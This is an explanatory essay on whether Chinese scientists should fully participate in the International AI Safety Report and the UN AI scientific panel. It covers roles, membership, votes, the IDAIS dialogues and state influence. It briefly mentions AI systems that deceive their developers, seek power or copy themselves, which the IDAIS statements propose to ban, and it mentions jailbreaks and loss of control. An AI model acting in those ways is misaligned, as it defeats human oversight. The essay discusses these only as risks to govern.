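# Should Chinese scientists fully participate in international AI risk assessments?

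## The two assessments and what full participation in them means

An international AI risk assessment is a published synthesis of the scientific evidence on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause. Its writers review other people's research and leave the testing of particular models to developers and government institutes. Two such assessments now exist. One is the International AI Safety Report ("the Bengio report"), which the British government commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The other is the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN Panel"), a group of forty experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

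Chinese scientists work on both assessments, and people disagree about how far their role should go. The question matters partly because China is a major developer of AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), China has 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, against 75 per cent for the United States, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An assessment without Chinese scientists would lack people who work close to AI development in one of the two countries.

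The Bengio report makes no policy recommendations, and the General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A scientist working on either assessment can therefore influence how governments understand the evidence, such as whether they see a danger as well documented or speculative, but cannot write rules that bind anyone.

### The Bengio report and its rules

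According to the UK government, thirty nations, including China, agreed at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An interim edition by 75 experts came out in May 2024, a first full edition by 96 experts in January 2025, and a second full edition with over 100 contributors in February 2026. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped the first four topics and covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to complement the UN Panel's work.

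The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the project's rules in February 2024. Governments can take part only through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each nation that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate one member. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being written and comments on drafts. The Chair picks everyone else, namely the writers and the senior advisers who guide them. He also has the final say on the report's scope and content, including its wording.

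If a government's nominee objects to a passage, the Chair and the Secretariat (the administrative staff) first try to bring the advisory panel to agreement. If that fails, the Chair decides. A near-final draft then goes back to the panel, and members who still disagree may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. No nominee, including China's, can block a finding under this procedure, and the most a nominee can insist on is a published dissent. The 2024 interim edition has a section headed "Differing views". The tables of contents of the two later editions list no such section, though a dissent could still appear in a footnote.

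It is less clear that these rules governed the 2026 edition. The sections on organisation and procedure applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the government promised to review and update the document before any further report. As of October 2025, four months before the second full edition came out, the only change recorded in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice was a new list of panel members, so no revised rules had appeared by then. The process Bengio and colleagues describe closely matches the old rules. The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers took in reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. But the description doesn't mention the dissenter's footnote, and it is uncertain whether a nominee could still have claimed one in 2026.

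### Who took part from China

Four people at Chinese institutions had named roles in the 2026 edition, counting by employer rather than nationality. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the Chinese government's nominee to its advisory panel. The edition names only the panel's countries, but the July 2025 membership list of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows Zeng beside China. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, are two of the 24 senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is one of 24 people in the writing group.

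The writing group sits below two lead writers, three chapter leads and four core writers, none of whom works at a Chinese institution. The 18 industry reviewers include no Chinese companies either, although the list is otherwise fairly international. It includes LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

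Chinese involvement was somewhat wider before 2026. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed the same four people and two more from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology: Leila Khalatbari as a writer and Pascale Fung, who later moved to Meta, as a senior adviser. All six returned in January 2025 in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which also acknowledged Zhipu.ai, a Beijing developer of large language models, as an industry reviewer. By 2026, Khalatbari, Fung and Zhipu.ai were no longer listed. The 2024 interim edition had named no company reviewers, so 2025 is the only year in which a Chinese developer had that role.

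These three departures may not mean much, since contributors of every nationality came and went between editions and nobody has published a reason for any of the three. Zhipu.ai may have declined an invitation, or the Secretariat may never have sent one. The lack of a Chinese developer among the 2026 reviewers still matters in practice, because company reviewers can correct errors about how their own models are built and tested.

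The American government's participation changed more. It had a nominee for the 2024 and 2025 editions, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and as late as July 2025 the UK government listed another Commerce official, Abby Warren. The United States is not among the countries named on the 2026 panel. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the content was the reason or whether this was another retreat from international commitments.

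American scientists stayed involved. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley helped write the 2026 edition, and the leading American companies reviewed it. China is in nearly the opposite position, with a government nominee but only one writer. Evidently a government can back the assessment while few of its country's scientists work on it, and scientists can work on it without their government's backing, so any argument about "Chinese participation" has to specify whether it concerns the government or the scientists.

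### The UN Panel

The UN Panel grew out of a complaint about which countries get to discuss AI governance. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. An advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel in September 2024. Member states endorsed the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set up the panel by consensus in August 2025.

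The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel a broader scope than Bengio's writers now have. Its forty members must synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. They must present one summary report a year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and may also write shorter briefs on particular themes. The Assembly limited the Panel's work to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons and battlefield uses.

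Selection began with an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, the Secretary-General drew up a list of forty, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration", but no government had a reserved seat. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and China, the United States and Germany each have two. Members serve in a personal capacity, which means they take no instructions from a government or employer.

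The Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote if the United States had not requested a recorded one. On 12 February 2026, it approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the American objection that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and that the organisation should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two more complaints. Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that might be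 "influenced by authoritarian regimes seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies", and criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

None of the quoted remarks names China or either Chinese member. The charge of overreach would also apply to a panel without Chinese scientists, and only the remark about authoritarian regimes concerns the panel's membership. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list.

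The two Chinese members are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Song, born in 1986, is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to KenaliTv's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*. The Associated Press calls him a dean and also links him to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. His biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members* stresses policy-making and industrial transformation alongside technical work. Wang, born in 1962, founded Alibaba Cloud, the e-commerce company's cloud-computing arm, and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Since July 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou. Neither has a role in the Bengio report, though Bengio himself, Balaraman Ravindran of India, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany have worked on both assessments.

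The public record shows that Song and Wang co-wrote the Panel's preliminary report, but not what either man contributed. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, they released the preliminary report on 1 July, with a comprehensive one due in 2027. All forty members are its authors, and they attribute no passage to any individual. The Fudan University article says the two men's presence made the assessment more complete from the viewpoint of the Global South, and notes that the report features Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the article connects neither man to any passage, and the members also cite French, American and Emirati open models.

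The members describe their text as a "broad consensus" and do not expect anyone to endorse every point. No government signs it off, and the United Nations states that the findings are not subject to its review or approval. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, contrasts this with the UN's climate panel, whose summaries for policymakers are approved by governments. Approving them has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should set its working rules. The British delegate asked the new members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the answer.

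### Six roles

Full participation here means taking part on the same terms as other countries' scientists in every role that an assessment offers. Six roles matter. Advisers comment on scope and direction, writers draft the text, reviewers check drafts that others have written, and leaders run the whole project or a chapter of it. Approvers have a say over the final text. Users of unpublished evidence see material, such as a company's confidential test results, that the public sees later or not at all.

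| Role | Bengio report, 2026 edition | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Zeng (government nominee), Yao, Zhang | No separate post; the Panel may consult outside experts |
| Writer | Ng | Song and Wang, as two of forty joint authors |
| Reviewer | Zeng, Yao, Zhang; no Chinese company | Song and Wang, with the other members |
| Leader | No Chinese scientist | No Chinese scientist; the co-chairs are from Canada and the Philippines |
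| Approver of the text | No country's nominee; under the 2024 rules the Chair decides | Song and Wang, within the consensus of the forty; no government |
| User of unpublished evidence | No country's scientists | No country's scientists |

Full participation is defined by the terms on which scientists take part, not by how many take part, so an empty cell does not by itself show unequal treatment. On the UN Panel, Song and Wang have the same formal standing as the two Americans. They could stand for co-chair, though one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. By this definition, Chinese scientists already participate fully in the Panel, at least formally.

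China's participation in the Bengio report is more mixed. Zeng has the same powers as any other nominee. The Chair chooses the writers and leads, and the 2024 rules neither reserve places for any country nor bar anyone from them. But only one of the 24 writers is based in China, with nobody above that level, which is low for a country that makes so many of the models under discussion. The report could add more Chinese writers, a Chinese chapter lead or a Chinese company as a reviewer without any change to the published rules.

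Access to unpublished evidence is different because neither body offers it to anyone. Both synthesise existing research. The 2024 principles make the openness of the process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", so some material might stay closed, but they give no contributor a right to see it. Letting Chinese scientists read confidential test results would therefore require a new role, and someone would first have to decide whether scientists from any country should have it.

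## Does including Chinese scientists make the findings more accepted and acted on?

A common argument for including Chinese scientists is about influence: if they help to write an assessment, their government is more likely to accept it and act on it. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, gave a short version in November 2023, writing that nobody can solve global problems of this kind without Chinese buy-in. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

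1. Chinese developers build a large share of frontier AI, so some of the risks arise in China.
2. An assessment without Chinese experts misses evidence.
3. Governments trust findings that their own scientists helped to write.
4. Governments that trust the findings act on them.

If the premises about risk and evidence are true, including Chinese experts would improve an assessment even if no government read it. The claim that their inclusion makes the findings more accepted and acted on also depends on the premises about trust and action, and the evidence for those is weaker.

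### How much frontier AI China builds

China has 15 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, far less than the American 75 per cent but more than the 10 per cent held by the rest of the world combined. Its share of notable AI models is larger, at about a third. The United Nations panel's preliminary report lists 59 such models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from everyone else. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and neither computing power nor the number of models measures how dangerous a country's AI is.

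How Chinese companies release their models may matter more than how many they build. Many publish the weights, and the UN Panel's members rate an open-weight developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none", because anyone can retrain the model and the developer can't see who is using it. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, the researcher Veronika Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. The economist Alicia García Herrero adds that recent Chinese models approach frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. When models are cheap and anyone can download them, their risks spread well beyond China.

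The premise about risk therefore holds, and the computing figures probably understate the risk. But the premise shows only that an assessment has to cover Chinese AI, which non-Chinese scientists could in principle do.

### What an assessment would miss

An assessment with no Chinese authors could still cite Chinese sources, because much of the research that the two assessments draw on is public and foreign researchers already follow Chinese AI policy closely. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Elmgren and Guest surveyed the Chinese bodies that test models and write standards. They found a June 2024 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a quasi-governmental institute, called AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about an AI takeover. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published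 by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a framework from China's standards committee TC260 with a separate tier for advanced systems, starting near 10²⁶ computing operations, which is roughly South Korea's reference point too.

Outsiders are less able than Chinese scientists to judge which Chinese sources matter. Elmgren and Guest note that because China had no single official safety institute, foreigners had to work out which organisations were authoritative and risked spending time on ones with little influence. A foreign writer has the same difficulty with Chinese papers and draft standards. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that peer review offers limited help, because researchers in this field often publish important work without it. An assessment may also need sources in many languages.

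Companies hold much of the newest evidence, having produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. A professor at Tsinghua may know little more than a professor at Stanford about a Chinese developer's unpublished tests. A Chinese company would probably add more here as a reviewer than another Chinese academic would, and the 2026 edition of the Bengio report had no Chinese company among its reviewers. So an assessment without Chinese experts would lose context and some evidence, but it would still have information about Chinese AI.

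### The Bletchley invitation

Politicians argued over the premises about trust and action before either assessment existed. In October 2023, former British prime minister Liz Truss wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit at Bletchley Park. According to Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security, and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. She also thought that the government's decision to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network should have guided the invitations.

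Sunak replied that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". He argued from China's importance as a developer and promised only an attempt, which did not address Truss's claim that agreement would not lead to action.

Conservatives who were wary of China disagreed. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the policy "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely called the invitation broadly good news, but warned that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way.

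Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave a more specific defence in City A.M.'s *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'* (which calls him Jonathan Berry). He said the world would not be safe if China used one method of ensuring safety and everyone else used another. He also said the summit would cover safety, and that Britain would share advances in the technology itself only with allies. His argument for common methods could hold even if the governments continued to distrust each other.

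The organisers limited China's attendance too. A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin expected Chinese officials to attend the first day but not the second, which was for like-minded countries. Horsfall's account, written after the summit, is a better guide to what happened. He says the officials attended both days but were not invited to a meeting on AI's safety and security risks. Either way, Britain wanted China's agreement without giving it access to every discussion. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recommended a similar mix of involvement and caution.

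China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the signatories affirmed that AI poses risks and committed to cooperate in identifying and reducing them. The declaration set no binding rules, so it required little of China. China did follow it by nominating an expert to the Bengio report's advisory panel, and it still had a nominee in 2026, when the United States had none. Truss was too pessimistic about this limited commitment, but nothing in the declaration was demanding enough to test her broader prediction.

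Henshall interviewed two researchers who disagreed about what might follow. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security said that American diplomats often see China put its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. Robert Trager of Oxford University responded by citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while on bad terms. If Trager is right, cooperation depends more on common interests than on trust, and including Chinese scientists would help mainly by showing Beijing where those interests lie.

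### The statement China didn't sign

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement on the science of AI safety. China attended but did not sign. Chinese scientists had helped to produce the interim report that Bengio's team presented at the same summit, but their involvement evidently wasn't enough to get their government to sign the statement.

That is weaker evidence against inclusion than it first appears. The signatories stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", which soon became a network of government-backed AI safety institutes. China had no national institute to put forward. Elmgren and Guest suggest that China hesitated over the network because bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the national role, because copying an American and British model would look bad for an aspiring leader, and because China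 might build an institute only to find itself unwelcome. None of these reasons is an objection to the science, though they are outsiders' guesses and concern the network more than the decision at Seoul.

The worry about being unwelcome had some basis. The organisers of the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November, invited Kenya but not China, although neither country had signed at Seoul.

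In July 2024 the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both senior advisers to the Bengio report, publicly urged China to establish a safety institute and join the network. By June 2025 China had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits leading Chinese AI thinkers with building it. Chinese scientists can apparently influence institutions at home, but it is unclear whether working on Bengio's report made Yao and Zhang more persuasive, since both were already prominent.

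### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang also convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a private series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. The table lists some signatories of the first three statements and some attendees of the Shanghai meeting.

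| Meeting | From Chinese institutions | From elsewhere | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang | Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Trager | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its developers, or help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
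| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Sam Bowman of Anthropic | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhou Bowen | Hinton, Russell, Gillian Hadfield, Trager | Mandatory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |

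The IDAIS statements show that prominent scientists from both sides can agree on quite specific and demanding proposals. They are weaker evidence about Chinese scientists in general, because those who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend the meetings. IDAIS's membership also overlaps heavily with the team behind the Bengio report, since Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Zeng work on both, so IDAIS is not an independent test of how well such cooperation works.

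The signatories' main reason for working together is that the danger is shared. In Beijing, they recalled that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. In Venice, they called AI safety a "global public good" because the risks cross borders. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the exchanges between scientists on arms control that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. These are good reasons for scientists to talk, but they don't establish that a published assessment needs authors from every side, since scientists can already talk through the dialogues.

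Governments have listened, but the organisers name none that has adopted any of the statements. The organisers say participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. Elmgren and Guest note that the Third Plenum, a major Communist Party meeting in 2024, called for "oversight systems" for AI safety, but they don't attribute this to the dialogues. In Shanghai, the latest meeting the organisers list, participants asked for red lines again, sixteen months after first proposing them.

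### Rigour and political acceptance

Pouget and colleagues, drawing on a workshop held by Oxford University's Martin School and the Carnegie Endowment, give the fullest account of why a government would trust an assessment more if its own scientists had worked on it. They write that scientific rigour by itself is "insufficient to achieve political buy-in" and that an assessment must also represent the range of existing perspectives. But their recommended method for winning acceptance is to involve policymakers in the drafting. Officials who have worked through a text know its contents and its authors, and they are more willing to use it afterwards.

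Requiring government approval makes an assessment slower and sometimes less candid. In the UN's climate panel, 195 governments approve each line of the summary for policymakers. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to reach a compromise. Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two assessments. Governments would help write a broad UN report, while independent scientists would control a faster annual report on advanced AI. They called China's inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success" when discussing who might host the scientists' report.

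The General Assembly created a panel of experts whose text governments don't approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific process inside the UN, which they thought might weaken the treatment of risk and lose the legitimacy that comes from governments taking part. If they are right, neither existing assessment gives governments the role most likely to win over Beijing, and more Chinese authors would only partly make up for that. Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's many authors, also writes for the Bengio report, so the paper isn't a detached view.

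Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine both features in one body. Experts with no current ties to government or industry would draft the report. A council of forty member states could then change the wording by a two-thirds vote, and any member could add a dissenting footnote. With all forty voting, a change would need 27 votes, so China could record its disagreement but couldn't rewrite a finding alone. They wanted a norm that the leading AI countries always sit on the council, because leaving them out would "significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy". This argument supports seating states and applies less directly to scientists who serve in a personal capacity.

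Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that exchanges led by scientists can make AI safety less political, partly because scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with admitting uncertainty. It also argues that including a wider range of scientists would improve buy-in. But it warns that some scientists have political biases, and that politicians can co-opt "independent" experts or blame them.

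These are informed judgements based largely on comparisons with climate and nuclear bodies. None of the three works tests whether a government trusts a report more when its own citizens are among the authors. In the clearest real case, American scientists are prominent in both assessments, yet their government declined to back the 2026 Bengio report and voted against the UN Panel. Nominees to the advisory panel don't always agree with the report either. Pouget and colleagues record that Ireland's nominee thought the interim report's tone "excessively negative". Including a country's scientists may make its government more likely to accept a report, but it clearly isn't enough when that government objects to the whole exercise.

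### From acceptance to action

The best evidence that China has used the findings comes from a private discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion without naming the speakers. Participants said that the three categories of risk in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and are driving further work to track those risks. If so, the reports have shaped how Chinese officials classify AI risks. But the summary doesn't identify the law, and a government can adopt a list of risks without requiring companies to do much about them.

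The borrowing doesn't show that Chinese authorship was the reason, either. California's law SB 53, which requires public reporting on AI risks, also draws on the Bengio report, according to the same discussion, and California has no nominee on the advisory panel. Officials there may have drawn on the report simply because it was useful, and the same could be true in Beijing.

Governments can also believe a finding but prioritise something else. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

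No one can compel governments to act on the findings. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the UN's new bodies as "mostly powerless", though able to encourage new norms. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American think tank AEI, says that UN resolutions on AI would be ineffective if either the United States or China pulled out. Chinese acceptance therefore matters a good deal to anyone who hopes for international action, but they would still have to persuade the American government.

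### Would exclusion produce a rival?

China is building its own international AI body even though Chinese scientists have worked on the Bengio report and sit on the UN Panel. Supporters of inclusion sometimes argue that China would do this if it were shut out of international bodies. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when Chinese scientists had already worked on two editions of the Bengio report. On 16 July 2026, five months after the General Assembly appointed two Chinese members to the UN Panel, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes an independent body outside the UN system, with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia among its members.

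WAICO isn't a rival assessment, however. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article and finds that members are to match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, build capacity, coordinate technical standards, cooperate on research and promote convergence with the UN's process. These tasks don't include synthesising evidence about risk. Speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

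Other countries had not always included China either. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, one day after Washington tightened its controls on exports of AI chips. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. The missing invitation to San Francisco and resentment over the chip controls may both have encouraged the project. But Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, sees a broader strategy in which China builds its own institutions while also working through the UN. If he is right, more places for Chinese scientists would have made little difference.

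A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. If the Bengio report and the UN Panel turned Chinese scientists away, China would have a stronger reason to start a competing assessment, though how much stronger is a guess. WAICO's members could create a scientific panel for it fairly easily, because the council can set up subsidiary bodies and the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Up to 29 governments might prefer that assessment.

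## Can Chinese scientists take part independently of their government?

Some people who accept that Chinese scientists have useful knowledge still doubt that they can speak freely. They fear that Beijing could use its scientists to shape an assessment without readers noticing. That would require four things to be true:

1. The Chinese state can choose who takes part from China, or keep people away.
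2. It can put pressure on those who take part, through their employers, permission to travel or the law.
3. The pressure changes the published text.
4. The assessments' rules don't catch the change.

There is good evidence that the state has this kind of power over its scientists, but very little evidence that it has used that power to change either assessment.

### Who gets to take part

The Chinese government directly chooses only one participant, Yi Zeng, whom it nominated to the Bengio report's advisory panel. Bengio picks the writers and senior advisers, and the UN Secretary-General drew up his list of forty names after an open call. But a government could discourage a scientist from applying without having a formal veto, and outsiders would seldom hear about it.

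Being chosen by the UN doesn't guarantee that a scientist is independent of the state either. In November 2024 Wang Jian, now one of the UN Panel's two Chinese members, became chief expert of a new AI committee at the World Internet Conference, an organisation that holds a yearly summit in China. Citing a statement by China's internet regulator, Jiang and Cao (2024) reported that the committee would help promote the country's perspective on governing AI. The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, also chairs the organisation, according to China Daily (2024). Wang can still judge evidence honestly, but before he joined the panel, whose members represent no government, he had taken a post meant partly to advance his government's view.

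The clearest evidence that Beijing keeps people away concerns companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained. This was guidance rather than a ban, but those who went had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Soon after, The Information reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, was holding some employees' passports.

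Academics seem to have more freedom, at least to visit Europe. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University, was in Paris that February to announce a new Chinese safety association. Travel limits also matter less for the UN Panel, which did most of its work online. They are more likely to be an obstacle for reviewers from Chinese companies. The 2026 Bengio report had no such reviewers, but nobody has shown that travel limits are the reason.

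### Employers and the law

Chinese universities are closer to the ruling party than most Western ones are to their governments. Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities follow national objectives. Zeng works for a state academy, sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy, and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. An employer who disliked a scientist's contribution could delay a promotion or a grant without giving any instruction that the UN might detect.

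The same ties give scientists some influence over the state. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for instance, chaired the advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. A scientist without these ties might be more independent, but would be less likely to persuade anyone in Beijing to act on an assessment.

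Critics often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 as proof that Chinese citizens can't refuse their government. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Lawyers dispute how far these duties go. In 2018 two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun argued, in a declaration that Huawei submitted to American regulators, that the law didn't let the state make companies plant backdoors in their equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording matters little when courts can't restrain the Party. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign commentators have read too much into Article 7, but he too doubts that the statute determines what the state can demand.

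For an AI assessment, the law is more relevant to what scientists might pass on to intelligence agencies than to what they might write. Asking an author to soften a sentence isn't intelligence work in any ordinary sense, and a private request from a university president would probably be enough to get the sentence changed.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA, the association that Fu announced in Paris, shows how hard it can be to separate Chinese scientists from the state. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

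Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support". After dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that claim credible but couldn't determine what the relationship was or which department had backed the association. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its website seems to exist only in English. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat, and suggests that the government may not have settled its approach to AI safety.

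Its main purpose is to represent China abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as an attempt to join international discussions after other countries left China out of their network of institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't appear to test models itself, though some of its members do. It has taken on a little domestic work since the launch. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name in 2025, but DeepSeek was not among them.

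Singer and colleagues think that the Party supports this work largely because it wants to take part in global discussions, while the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk. If that is right, the state and the scientists are using each other, the state to gain a place in discussions abroad and the scientists to be heard at home. The scientists are therefore neither fully independent nor mere government mouthpieces.

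### What Beijing wants and what its scholars say

In international forums, the Chinese government has usually put development first. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building. China's 2023 domestic rules on generative AI require companies to carry out safety assessments, but Singer and colleagues note that these focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content.

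China's best-known AI safety scholars were instead warning about human extinction and loss of control over AI. Zeng signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he also warned the UN Security Council about extinction. Xue co-wrote a paper in *Science* on the possible irreversible loss of human control over AI. Andrew Yao told a major conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Officials were in the audience, and Xi Jinping had sent him a public letter of praise weeks earlier.

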